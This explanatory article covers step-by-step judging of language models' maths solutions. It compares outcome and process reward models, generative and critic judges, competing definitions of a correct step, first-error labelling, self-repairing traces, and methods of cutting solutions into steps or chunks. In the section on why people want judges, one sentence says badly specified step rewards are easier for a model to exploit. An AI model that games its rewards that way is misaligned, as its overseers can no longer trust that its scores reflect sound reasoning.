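# Judging reasoning steps in language models' maths solutions: chunk labels, reward models and error location

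## What step-by-step judging is and the terms it uses

Step-by-step judging means checking a language model's solution to a maths problem by giving a verdict on each part of the reasoning, as a teacher marks the working as well as the answer. A second model usually gives these verdicts. The practice took its present shape in two studies, by DeepMind in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023, which compared feedback on final answers with feedback on individual steps.

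A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. Given a maths problem, the model writes its working and then the answer. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides the full text into the query, the reasoning trace and the answer. The trace is all the written reasoning, and a step is one unit of it that receives a verdict. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study, treats the model as a rule that takes the problem and the steps so far and returns the next step. A prefix is the problem together with the steps up to a given point. Every step builds on its prefix, so a mistake becomes a premise for the steps after it.

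### A solution with one false identity

The problem below asks for an integer n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. It comes from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a test set of 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the earliest error. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, wrote the solution in five paragraphs, and *ProcessBench* numbers them from 0.

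| Paragraph | What the solution does | Is it sound? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Recalls that cosine repeats every 360° | Yes |
| 1 | Subtracts 360° from 568° and gets cos 568° = cos 208° | Yes |
| 2 | Uses cos θ = cos(180° − θ) to get cos 208° = cos(−28°) | No: the identity is false |
| 3 | Uses cos(−θ) = cos θ to get cos(−28°) = cos 28° | Yes, taken alone |
| 4 | Concludes that n = 28 | Only if paragraph 2 holds |

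The correct identity is cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ, with a minus sign. Paragraph 2 bases its formula on the symmetry of cosine about 180°, but that symmetry gives cos θ = cos(360° − θ), so cos 208° = cos 152° and n = 152. A calculator shows the mistake, since cos 568° is about −0.883 and cos 28° is about +0.883. Paragraph 2 is the first error, meaning the earliest step that contains a mistake, so the experts labelled the item 2.

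### Checking the answer and checking the steps

The check that takes the least work compares the final answer with an answer key. Here 28 does not match 152, so the solution fails. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an outcome reward is 1 if a verifier accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. A process reward is a sum r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where each term scores one step, given the problem and the steps before it. The cosine solution gets an outcome reward of 0, which applies equally to its two sound opening paragraphs and to the false identity.

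A solution can also match the key when its working is wrong. Suppose the last paragraph had wrongly added that any n below 180 must lie in the second quadrant, so that n = 180 − 28 = 152. The two errors would have cancelled, and the solution would have passed. Estimates of how often this happens differ. The ProcessBench experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of right-answer solutions to grade-school problems and in 51.8% at the hardest level. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), which used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, reports very few mismatches between answer and working on the 500 problems of MATH-500.

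Uesato's group measured two error rates on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The final-answer error rate is the share of problems that a model answers wrongly. The trace error rate is the share of right-answer solutions in which human annotators find at least one wrong step. One model, trained only on whether its final answers were right, had a final-answer error rate of 16.6%. Another, trained to imitate human-written solutions, had a similar rate of 14.8%, but their trace error rates were 12.4% and 4.4% respectively. The trace error rates are noisy. They rise to 22.8% and 8.3% if one annotator's objection is enough to count a solution as flawed, and fall to 2.1% and 0.6% if both annotators must object. In each case, the first model's rate is roughly three times the second's.

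### Four kinds of judge

An *outcome reward model* (ORM) takes a problem and a complete solution and outputs one number, an estimate of the probability that the solution is correct. Its training labels usually come from checking the final answer. A good ORM gives the cosine solution a number near 0, but that number doesn't show that the error is in paragraph 2.

An ORM differs from its step-level counterpart more in its training labels than in its format. The ORMs that Uesato and colleagues trained make a prediction after every step, but each step carries the label of the final answer. All five steps of the cosine solution would therefore be labelled "incorrect", including the two with nothing wrong in them. Even so, these ORMs' predictions on GSM8K agreed better with human verdicts on the steps than with the final-answer labels used in training. The DeepMind team found this surprising and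 warned that it might be specific to the dataset.

A *process reward model* (PRM) takes the same text and gives each step a score. In the OpenAI study *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a PRM to predict, at the end of each step, whether that step is correct. They trained it on human labels, which they released as the dataset PRM800K. On the cosine solution, a PRM might return 0.98, 0.96, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.10 (the figures are invented). With a cut-off of 0.5, the first error is taken to be paragraph 2, the first step with a score below the cut-off. To compare whole solutions, Lightman's group multiplied the step probabilities together, which here gives about 0.002.

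They also trained only on steps up to and including the first mistake, so the cosine solution would yield three labels: positive, positive, negative. This made the comparison with the ORM cleaner, because process feedback then adds only the location of the first mistake. Both outcome and process feedback show that every step of a correct solution is fine and that a wrong solution contains a mistake.

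A *generative judge* is a model trained to write an analysis of a step before giving a verdict. The judge in *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) receives the problem, the reasoning so far and one new step, and writes an analysis that ends in "Positive" or "Negative". On the cosine solution, a good judge of this type returns Positive for paragraphs 0 and 1 and Negative for paragraph 2, with a sentence or two about the missing minus sign. Some generative judges assess the whole solution in one pass. The verifier in *LeanPRM* (2026), which marks proofs written in ordinary language, writes out its reasoning, a label for every step and an overall verdict. It earns no reward in training if its verdict contradicts its labels.

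A *critic model* is a general language model that is prompted to find errors, without special training for the task. It is given the problem and the numbered paragraphs of the solution. Under the ProcessBench prompt, which the evaluation toolkit EvalScope reproduces, the model must review the solution paragraph by paragraph and then return the index of the earliest error, or −1 if there is none.

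QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from November 2024, is a judge of this kind, and Zheng and colleagues print its critique of the cosine solution. The model accepts paragraphs 0 and 1, then examines the identity in paragraph 2. It goes through several related identities and then tries a number. Since cos 30° is √3/2 and cos 150° is −√3/2, the identity cannot hold. The critique ends with the index 2, in agreement with the experts. It makes a small error along the way, describing cos θ = cos(360° − θ) as a symmetry about 360°, although that formula reflects angles about 180°. This does not affect the score, because only the index is graded.

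Researchers use these names loosely. Lee and Hockenmaier note that "process reward model" (PRM) can in the broadest sense mean any model that gives feedback on each step, but in practice mostly means a language model with a small scoring layer on top. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, count generative judges as one type of PRM.

### Why people want such judges

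One motive for judging steps is oversight. Unlike the cosine problem, a new proof has no answer key, and few people may be able to check it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on unsolved maths problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) recounts. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two relied. It was the same sort of slip as the one in paragraph 2, but there was no known answer, like the cosine problem's 152, to reveal it. Lightman and colleagues had argued three years earlier that, without an easily checked final answer, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake.

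Judges also help to choose among solutions. In Best-of-N, a model samples N solutions to one problem and the system keeps the one that the judge scores highest. An alternative is a majority vote over final answers, but this works badly when the samples share a misconception. If seven of ten solutions to the cosine problem relied on the false identity, the vote would return 28. A judge that recognised the identity as false could still pick a solution that ends in 152.

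Finally, a judge's scores can serve as rewards in training. With a reward for each step, the learning algorithm can identify which part of a long solution to reinforce. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) also argues for step rewards on safety grounds, because rewarding each sound step directly trains a model to reason in ways that people endorse, whereas rewarding the answer may reinforce a bad process that happens to work. However, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that step rewards are harder to collect and, if badly specified, easier for a model to exploit.

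### Three choices: how to cut, how to label, how to judge

The usual way to cut a solution into steps is to split the text at blank lines, which can separate a sentence from the equation it introduces. This could split paragraph 2 of the cosine solution into separate fragments for the claim of symmetry, the false formula and its application to 208°. The fragment about symmetry is true by itself. Xiong and colleagues instead taught the model that writes the solutions to divide them into chunks, which are steps cut by meaning, so that each serves one purpose and a judge can assess it as a whole.

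Training a judge requires labels. People can supply them by reading the steps, as the ProcessBench experts did. A cheaper method needs only the answer key. It samples rollouts, which are completions that a model writes from a given prefix, and counts how many reach the right answer. The share that succeed estimates the Q-value of that point in the solution, which is the probability that this particular model reaches the right answer from there. Rollouts that start after paragraph 1 of the cosine solution have a fair chance of reaching 152. Those that start after paragraph 2 have the false identity in their prefix and should mostly end at 28, unless the model goes back and corrects the error. A label based on this drop in success would mark paragraph 2 as bad without anyone reading it.

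The last choice is whether the judge returns a bare score or a written analysis, and how much of the solution it sees. A judge that reads forwards sees only the prefix. If it accepts the false identity, it will find no new error in paragraph 3, and the mistake shows only when someone puts 28 back into the original equation and gets the wrong sign. The judge may then mark paragraph 4 as the error. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the step where an error enters a solution from the step where it becomes visible, and argues that a judge needs to see what comes after a step, as well as what comes before it, to tell the two apart.

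## When a reasoning step counts as wrong

The false identity in the cosine solution is wrong by any standard. Many steps are harder to classify, because researchers use the word "correct" for four different properties. They may call a step correct because it is true, because it follows from the problem and the earlier steps, because it brings the answer closer, or because it leaves the model a good chance of reaching the right answer.

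### Four meanings of "correct"

The table's examples are steps in solving 2x + 3 = 11, which has the solution x = 4. Each row describes a step that has one property of a pair but lacks the other.

| Properties compared | Step | How the verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|
| True, follows | "So x = 4", written after the slip 2x = 9 | True, but half of 9 is 4.5 |
| True, useful | "11 is a prime number" | True, but no help in finding x |
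| True, good chance | "2x = 9", written by a model that always checks its answer | False, but the check will probably expose the slip |
| Follows, useful | "Squaring both sides gives (2x + 3)² = 121" | Follows, but leads nowhere: the new equation is harder and has a second solution, x = −7 |
| Follows, good chance | "So x = 4.5", written after 2x = 9 by a model that never checks | Follows from 2x = 9, but the model will now answer wrongly |
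| Useful, good chance | "3 + 2x = 11" | No progress, but the chance of success is as high as before |

In the top row, the model makes two mistakes that cancel out. It subtracts 3 from 11 and gets 9 instead of 8, then halves 9 and gets 4 instead of 4.5, so its answer matches the key. A judge that looked only for false statements would reject 2x = 9 and accept x = 4, while one that checked each inference would reject both steps.

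Lee and Hockenmaier call the second property validity. They group the last two under utility, which some researchers measure as progress along a known solution and others as the probability of success. Their survey also includes coherence. A step is coherent if the earlier steps supply what it needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if no earlier step explains the 42. Deleting a line from a sound proof can make the next line incoherent but still valid, because a reader could still deduce it. How much a writer may leave out is partly a matter of taste.

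The human labels in PRM800K combine several of these properties. According to the labelling instructions of Lightman and colleagues, a neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress. All other steps are negative. Progress mattered early in the project, when labellers chose among alternative next steps and the solution continued from a positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made little progress.

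Labels based on rollouts measure only the chance of reaching a correct answer. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, object that PRMs therefore show whether a step could lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is correct in any absolute sense. The objection is fair for PRMs trained on rollouts, but not for those trained on human verdicts. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes one way rollout labels go wrong. A model continues from a wrong step, corrects the error and reaches the right answer, so the wrong step gets credit for the success. The paper proposes having a language model read each successful rollout and no longer counting it as a success if a later step explicitly corrected the one being judged.

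Lee and Hockenmaier compared published scores for the same judges on ProcessBench, where people had marked validity, and in Best-of-N selection, where only the final answer counts. The two sets of scores agreed only partly. Process reward models trained on rollout labels were clearly worse at finding invalid steps than those trained from the same base model on validity labels.

### Why judging stops at the first error

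The task in ProcessBench is to find only the first error, because verdicts on later steps are ambiguous. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a solution that calculates x = 2 when the correct value is x = 3. If the next line were x + 4 = 6, one careful marker could accept it because the addition is right for x = 2, and another could reject it because the true value is 7. This conflict cannot arise before the first error, since whatever follows from true premises is also true.

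Later papers cite Lightman's group for this argument, but the group gave practical reasons for stopping at the first mistake. They wanted a cleaner comparison with the ORM and a similar labelling cost for both kinds of feedback.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, turn the argument into a definition. For them, a step is erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what precedes it. They attach labels to prefixes instead of single steps. In a solution of T steps, τ_t is the prefix that ends with step t. Its label y(τ_t) is 1 if it contains an error and 0 if it does not. Adding a step cannot remove an error, so

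y(τ_{t+1}) ≥ y(τ_t),

and the label of the whole solution is the largest of its prefix labels:

y(τ_T) = max{y(τ_1), …, y(τ_T)}.

Once a prefix is wrong, every extension of it is also wrong. The five prefixes of the cosine solution have the labels 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Paragraph 3 states a true identity, but the prefix ending there is still labelled 1 because it includes the error in paragraph 2. Since the labels never return to 0, a five-step solution has only six possible label sequences, compared with 32 if each label could be chosen independently. Each sequence corresponds to one position of the first error, or to no error at all, so labelling prefixes and finding the first error are the same task.

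*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) presents a reward model designed to give high scores up to the first error and low scores from that step on. Its scores follow this pattern in two example solutions. A competing model, PQM, could give high scores again after a fatal mistake.

Prefix labels fail to distinguish a new mistake from valid reasoning based on a false premise. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) separate the two by linking each step to its premises, the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. A step with a miscalculation or a bad inference of its own is a "native error". A valid step with at least one wrong premise, like x + 4 = 6 above, is an "accumulation error". Under this scheme, paragraph 3 of the cosine solution is correct, because cos(−28°) = cos 28° needs no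 earlier step, and paragraph 4 is an accumulation error.

The models that Mukherjee and colleagues tested, from 2024, rarely recognised accumulation errors unaided. On wrong-answer solutions to GSM8K problems, GPT-4o identified 13% of these errors and Llama 3.1 70B identified 12% when each saw all the preceding text. When the models first picked out the premises of each step and then checked the step against those alone, the figures rose to 45% and 58%. Part of this gain comes from the procedure itself, because the model has to find only the native errors, and a search through the premise links then flags every step that depends on one. However, Llama's accuracy on correct steps fell from 97% to 89%. The reference labels came from another model, o1-preview, and the researchers found problems with five of the error labels when they manually checked 71 samples.

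### How strict the standard should be

Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators four kinds of error to look for:

- **Mathematical errors:** wrong calculations, algebra or use of formulas.
- **Logical errors:** invalid deductions and unwarranted assumptions.
- **Conceptual errors:** misunderstandings of a concept or of the problem.
- **Completeness errors:** missing conditions or justifications that affect whether the solution is valid.

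The list was a guide, and the annotators could also use their own judgement. They did not record the type of each error, because Zheng's group thought the categories were too hard to apply consistently.

Hard2Verify, whose annotators marked every step of solutions to Olympiad problems, is stricter and counts a step as wrong if it relies on an earlier error, even if the step's own reasoning is sound. If step 1 states that 1 + 1 = 3 and step 2 adds 5 to get 8, both steps are wrong, although 3 + 5 is 8. Many school exams instead allow for an "error carried forward", so that a pupil loses marks for a slip but not for sound work based on it. Pandit and colleagues took Hard2Verify's rule from mathematics competitions, where only a fully correct solution earns full marks.

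Insufficient justification also makes a step wrong. When a step uses a theorem, the annotator checks that the theorem's assumptions hold and that the solution states and applies its conclusion properly. A line such as "Case 2 follows by a similar argument" passes only if the annotator confirms that the argument works for that case. In one proof, Claude Sonnet 4 used Weyl's equidistribution theorem, a result about how evenly the multiples of an irrational number spread out. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted the step, but the annotators rejected it because the case analysis left out a branch and the use of the theorem lacked an explicit estimate.

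ProcessBench's completeness errors also include missing support, so the two standards differ only in degree on that point. After the first error, ProcessBench leaves the remaining steps unlabelled, whereas Hard2Verify labels each one and rejects those that depend on the mistake. A later step that doesn't depend on it, such as a separate case in a proof, can still be marked correct, so Hard2Verify's labels can return to "correct" after an error, unlike the prefix labels of Jia's group.

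### Traces that repair their own mistakes

"Once wrong, stays wrong" assumes that a model never retracts a step, but reasoning models, which write long traces before they answer, often do. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) includes a trace for the problem of finding which of five runners had the second highest average speed. Briana ran 4 units of distance in 2.5 units of time, so her speed was 1.6.

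| Steps | What the trace does | "Once wrong, stays wrong" | Labels from Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Sets out the data and the method | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Gives Briana's speed as 0.625, which is 2.5 ÷ 4 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 6–7 | Uses that figure and ranks Carla second | Wrong | Wrong |
| 8 | Rechecks the speeds, but repeats the inverted division | Wrong | Wrong |
| 9 | Notices that 4 ÷ 2.5 is 1.6 and ranks Briana second | Wrong | Correct |
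| 10–11 | Confirms the speeds and answers "Briana" | Wrong | Correct |

The last column follows two rules. Under *error propagation*, a step that builds on an earlier mistake is wrong unless it corrects the mistake or starts a new approach. Under *error cessation*, a step after a mistake is correct if it repairs the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach. OpenAI's o1 model applied these rules, and Yang's group trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on the resulting 1.7 million examples.

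They first tested existing PRMs on solutions that all reached the right answer, though some contained a mistake that the model later corrected. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the repaired ones. Skywork-PRM-7B accepted 93% and 59%, and MathShepherd-PRM-7B accepted 79% and 27%. Whether these drops are failures depends on what "correct" means. A repaired solution contains a false step, so a judge that applies the first-error rule should reject it.

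The new PRM was better at judging single steps, with an F1 of 0.828 against 0.768 for the best existing model. This is the usual F1, which combines precision and recall, not the ProcessBench score. However, people and o1 had labelled the test steps by the same two rules that shaped the new model's training data. The other PRMs had learned different definitions of a correct step, which explains part of the gap.

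Choosing among 64 solutions per problem avoids that difficulty, because only the final answer is checked. On MATH-500, the new PRM picked a solution with the right answer for 81.6% of problems, and the next best PRM did so for 77.8%. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition with 30 problems, it tied with MathShepherd at 26.7%. Yang's group ranked solutions by the score of the last step, which suits labels that can return to correct after an error. If they had multiplied the step scores, as Lightman's group did, the low score of step 5 would have lowered the Briana solution's overall score even though the solution repaired the error.

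The first-error rule loses information on such traces. Training that stops at the first error would use five of the eleven steps in the Briana trace and none of the correction. The rule also gives the same label to this trace and to one that ends with Carla, so a judge can't learn from these labels to tell a successful correction from a failed one.

Its defenders can point to another experiment by Yang's group, which compared the new labels with first-error labels. When both methods labelled the same solutions, the first-error labels led to 78.0% on MATH-500 in the choice among 64 solutions, against 79.2% for the new labels. When the researchers added more solutions so that both methods had the same number of labels, the first-error labels also reached 79.2%. On the AIME the new labels stayed ahead, but only by two problems out of 30. Most of the benefit on MATH-500 seems to come from getting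 more labels out of each solution, which matters when solutions are expensive to label.

Early mistakes also affect the final answers of models that can correct themselves. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* that the first step has a disproportionate influence on the final answer in the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families. They used a reward model to keep only promising first steps, which cut the computation needed to generate solutions by up to 70% without reducing accuracy. A judge that reliably catches the earliest error is enough for this kind of filtering.

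Jia and colleagues propose keeping the rule but applying it to a graph of the reasoning, in which each conclusion is linked to the statements that support it. When the model retracts a conclusion, that conclusion would be removed from the graph, and the judge would assess only what remains. After step 9 of the Briana trace, the figure 0.625 and the rankings based on it would be gone, and the remaining argument would contain no error. A fall in the predicted probability of error from one step to the next would then indicate a repair. Jia and colleagues describe this as a conceptual extension and report no experiment on it.

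The proposal needs a reliable way to tell which steps a model has withdrawn. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains models to mark each step as an ordinary solution step, a signal that the previous step is wrong, or a corrected replacement. Removing the faulty step is then simple if the model catches the mistake at once. In the Briana trace, the model took four steps to catch it, and by then three other steps depended on the wrong speed.

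## How a solution is cut into steps or chunks

Before anyone can judge a step, someone must decide where it begins and ends. In their survey of process reward models (PRMs), Zheng and colleagues find that the field has no principled way to do this. Frequent cuts produce fragments that mean little alone, and a PRM may give sound reasoning a low score because of where it was cut. With very few cuts, a PRM loses most of the detail that distinguishes it from an outcome reward model (ORM).

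### Blank lines and fixed lengths

Blank lines are a convenient place to cut, because language models tend to leave one between thoughts. In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) advise against cutting at every sentence, because a step in a mathematical argument often takes several sentences. The PRM800K dataset also uses line breaks, and *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites it as a sign that paragraph breaks often match the natural subgoals of a solution, but acknowledges that cutting rules have had little direct testing.

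Xiong and colleagues give an example of how the rule can go wrong. The problem asks for f(5), where f(x) equals x − 3 when x is at least 6, and f(f(x + 5)) when x is below 6. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, solves it correctly in seven paragraphs, but dividing the solution by purpose gives only three chunks.

| Paragraph | What it does | Chunk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restates the function and plans to use its second rule | 1: expand f(5) |
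| 2 | Gets f(5) = f(f(10)), since 5 < 6 | 1 |
| 3 | Gets f(10) = 7, since 10 ≥ 6 | 2: find the inner value and substitute it |
| 4 | Concludes that f(5) = f(7) | 2 |
| 5 | Gets f(7) = 4, since 7 ≥ 6 | 3: finish the calculation |
| 6 | Concludes that f(5) = 4 | 3 |
| 7 | States the final answer, 4 | 3 |

Cutting at blank lines separates the calculation in paragraph 3 from its only use, in paragraph 4. Paragraphs 1 and 7 contain almost nothing to check. In another of the group's examples, about complex numbers, one piece contains only the words "Similarly, for the second term, we have:", with the equation in the next piece. That solution has 21 pieces when cut at blank lines and five when cut by purpose.

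The rule's results also depend on how each model formats its solutions. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) applied the same blank-line rule to four models and had to exclude between 0% and 14% of the steps, depending on the model. The instructions told the models to put each step on its own line, but the rule looked for blank lines, so a model that followed the instructions literally could produce a solution with no cuts. The study it set out to reproduce used text markers instead and excluded none of its 1,474 steps.

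One remedy is to cut at blank lines and then merge the short pieces. *CALM* (2026), a method for shortening long traces, uses simple cues in the wording to assign each paragraph a rough role, such as calculation or verification. It then joins neighbouring paragraphs with compatible roles. The target is 200 to 1,000 characters per step.

Another option is to cut after a fixed number of tokens, regardless of layout, as *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does for simplicity. These cuts can fall in the middle of a sentence or an equation. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared ways of cutting in a system where a PRM guides the solution by comparing possible continuations at each cut. Accuracy was 79.9% with cuts at blank lines, 77.2% with a cut every 128 tokens and 73.0% with a cut every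 64. The 64-token version used the PRM most often, about nine times per solution compared with seven for blank lines, so the position of the cuts seems to have mattered more than their number. The experiment measured how well the system solved problems, so it gives only indirect evidence about finding errors.

### Cutting where the model is uncertain

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a low probability for the token it produces may indicate a real decision. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveStep*, cut at these points. Their measure of confidence for token i of a solution s to question q is

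c_i = p(s_i | q, s_1, …, s_{i−1}),

the probability that the model gave to the token it actually wrote. They set a threshold so that about 2% of all tokens fall below it, and each of those tokens ends a step. The 2% comes, by a loose analogy, from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on how much human thinking is deliberate.

This method rarely cuts at line breaks, because the model is usually confident about where a line ends. Newlines made up only 2.7% of the cut points in the maths training data. Mathematical expressions made up 3.85% of the tokens but 21% of the cut points. In the group's example, 3 × (1 + 1), a cut falls where the model has to write the value of 1 + 1.

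Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More Bang for the Buck*, use entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If P_v is the probability of token v, the entropy at position t is

H_t = −Σ_v P_v log P_v.

Their method, EDU-PRM, cuts wherever H_t exceeds 1.0, ignoring opening brackets and similar symbols because the model can be uncertain about them for reasons unrelated to the reasoning. With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69 and three give 1.10, so a cut usually means that several continuations are plausible. The method also branches at each cut, continuing once from each of the two most likely tokens. This produces a tree of solutions, whose final answers are used to label the fragments.

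Other methods combine these signals with the text or with a PRM. *Pinpointing crucial steps* (2025) starts with the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy and cuts only at those that mark a transition, such as "thus" or "however". *PRPO* (2026) cuts at spikes in entropy and scores each segment with a PRM. It doesn't rely on written markers such as "Step", on the grounds that many models don't produce them consistently.

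There is some evidence that uncertain tokens are decision points. *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026) found that high-entropy tokens coincide with large jumps in the expected reward more often than chance. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) found that, when training Qwen3-4B-Base to solve problems, cuts based on token probability gave better results than cuts at newlines or every 200 tokens. Both studies concern training the solver, the model that writes the solutions, and cuts that are good for assigning credit in training may not be good for judging steps.

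The evidence is weaker for judges. Liu and colleagues tested their PRMs with scores taken at low-confidence points and with scores taken at five random positions. In choosing among 64 solutions, the Llama-based PRM reached 90.5% with low-confidence points and 90.2% with random ones. The Mistral-based PRM did better with random points, at 87.0% against 85.8%. They present this as a sign that their PRMs generalise well. It also means that the exact scoring positions matter little for choosing solutions once a PRM has been trained this way.

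Cao and colleagues used ProcessBench to measure whether a PRM could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Their 72-billion-parameter model was right on 88.4% of the MATH solutions, compared with 87.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. These figures don't measure whether the models found the first error, and they aren't comparable with standard ProcessBench scores.

Belkhiter and colleagues object that uncertainty-based cutting often cuts between equations and requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which providers of closed models may not offer. A fragment that ends halfway through a formula is also hard for a human marker or a generative judge to assess, since both need a complete claim.

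### Asking a model to make the cuts

A second language model can split a finished solution into steps by meaning. *AbductionBench* (2026), a test of inference to the best explanation, prompts this model to copy the text exactly and not to judge it. The model is to keep any step boundaries the solver has marked, by numbering or otherwise. If there are none, each step is one inferential move, and a new step starts when the solver turns to something else.

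*Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) uses hand-written rules based on transition words, to avoid the uncertainty that a second model would add. A third option is for the solver to mark the boundaries as it writes. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) does this by prompting the solver to wrap every step in numbered tags. Belkhiter and colleagues consider such prompting unreliable because the models haven't been trained to do this, and note that the tags also use up tokens.

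### Chunks-of-thought

Xiong and colleagues, most of them at Meta, published a method in August 2025 that trains the solver to make the cuts. They call the resulting pieces "chunks-of-thought". Three rules define a good chunk:

- **One purpose:** everything in the chunk serves a single objective, such as setting up an equation or completing a calculation.
- **Unbroken logic:** the lines form a continuous argument.
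- **Clear transition:** a new chunk starts when the work enters a new phase, for example when it moves from solving for a variable to checking the answer.

The training data come from the solver's own solutions:

1. The solver, Qwen2.5-Instruct with either 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, writes 16 solutions to each of 20,000 problems from the NuminaMath-CoT collection.
2. The researchers discard solutions with wrong answers and keep up to four correct ones per problem.
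3. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, divides each solution into chunks by inserting tags according to the three rules. It does this eight times per solution.
4. The researchers keep only the versions that follow the format and reproduce the original text exactly.
5. They fine-tune the solver on these tagged solutions, so that it learns to write the tags while solving a problem.

The exact-match filter removes any version in which the larger model reworded or corrected the solution. It doesn't test the quality of the boundaries, so an exact copy with badly placed tags would pass. The examples also come only from solutions with correct answers, but a judge is most useful on incorrect solutions, where the reasoning may be harder to divide.

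The fine-tuning reduced the average number of steps per solution from 9.6 to 6.0 for the 1.5B model and from 9.9 to 6.8 for the 7B model. Accuracy on MATH-500 barely changed, rising from 44.2% to 44.7% for the smaller model and staying at 73.3% for the larger one. The solutions became slightly longer, so the drop in steps comes from larger chunks, not shorter reasoning.

Labelling takes less compute when a solution has fewer steps. The group sampled 16 rollouts after each step to estimate its Q-value. For the 1.5B model, this would mean about 154 rollouts per average solution with blank-line cuts and 96 with chunks. Even with chunks, labelling for the 7B model took about 14 days on eight A100 GPUs.

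### Whether chunks make a better judge

Xiong's group tested the effect on judging by training 1.5B judges on both kinds of steps and comparing their average ProcessBench scores. They used two kinds of rollout label. An absolute label is positive if any rollout continuing from the step succeeds, while a ratio label depends on how the success rate after the step compares with the rate before it. Some judges learned to output the label directly through supervised fine-tuning. Others used reinforcement learning to learn to write an analysis before the verdict, with a reward when the verdict matched the label.

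| Labels and training | Blank-line steps | Chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute, supervised | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| Ratio, supervised | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Absolute, reinforcement learning | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Ratio, reinforcement learning | 31.0 | 36.2 |

With supervised training, how the solution was cut made almost no difference. With reinforcement learning, chunks added 3.7 points for absolute labels and 5.2 for ratio labels. Most of the gain came on harder problems. With ratio labels, the score rose by 0.6 points on GSM8K, but by 9.0 on OlympiadBench and 7.1 on Omni-MATH, two sets of competition problems. A row in another of the paper's tables, which gives 32.4 for a judge without chunks under ratio labels, is probably mislabelled, because it repeats the absolute-label results almost exactly.

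The researchers' explanation is that chunking removes noisy and uninformative steps, which do more harm in reinforcement learning than in supervised training. Another possible reason is that only the judges trained by reinforcement learning wrote an analysis. A step such as "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" contains nothing to analyse, but a judge that only outputs a label can learn to accept such fragments by default. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the two groups of judges differed in both training method and output. It also covers only the smaller model, so the gain for a stronger judge is unknown.

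All these judges were tested on the same steps, which neither cutting method had produced. ProcessBench supplies solutions already divided into paragraphs, with breaks that another language model had redrawn. According to Zheng and colleagues, these solutions average 7.1 steps, which is closer to the 1.5B solver's 6.0 chunks than to its 9.6 blank-line pieces. Part of the advantage might therefore come from training on steps of about the same size as those in the test. A benchmark with fixed steps can show that chunks are good training material, but not how accurately a judge would locate errors in solutions divided into chunks.

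### What coarser chunks cost

A larger chunk gives a judge more context but makes a negative verdict less informative. Another example from Xiong and colleagues asks for a two-digit number that leaves a remainder of 11 when it divides 5655 and 14 when it divides 5879. Splitting the solution at blank lines gives 12 pieces, while splitting it by purpose gives four chunks.

The second chunk contains two separate mistakes. It factorises 5644 as 2² × 7 × 11², which equals 3,388, and 5865 as 3 × 5 × 13², which equals 2,535. It then lists 7, 11 and 143 as common divisors, although even the two false factorisations share no factor except 1. (The correct value of N is 17.) The blank-line version puts the factorisations and the list of divisors in different pieces, so a judge can identify the factorisations as the first error. In the chunked version, a negative verdict covers both mistakes, and someone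 has to read the judge's analysis or check the chunk line by line to find the first one.

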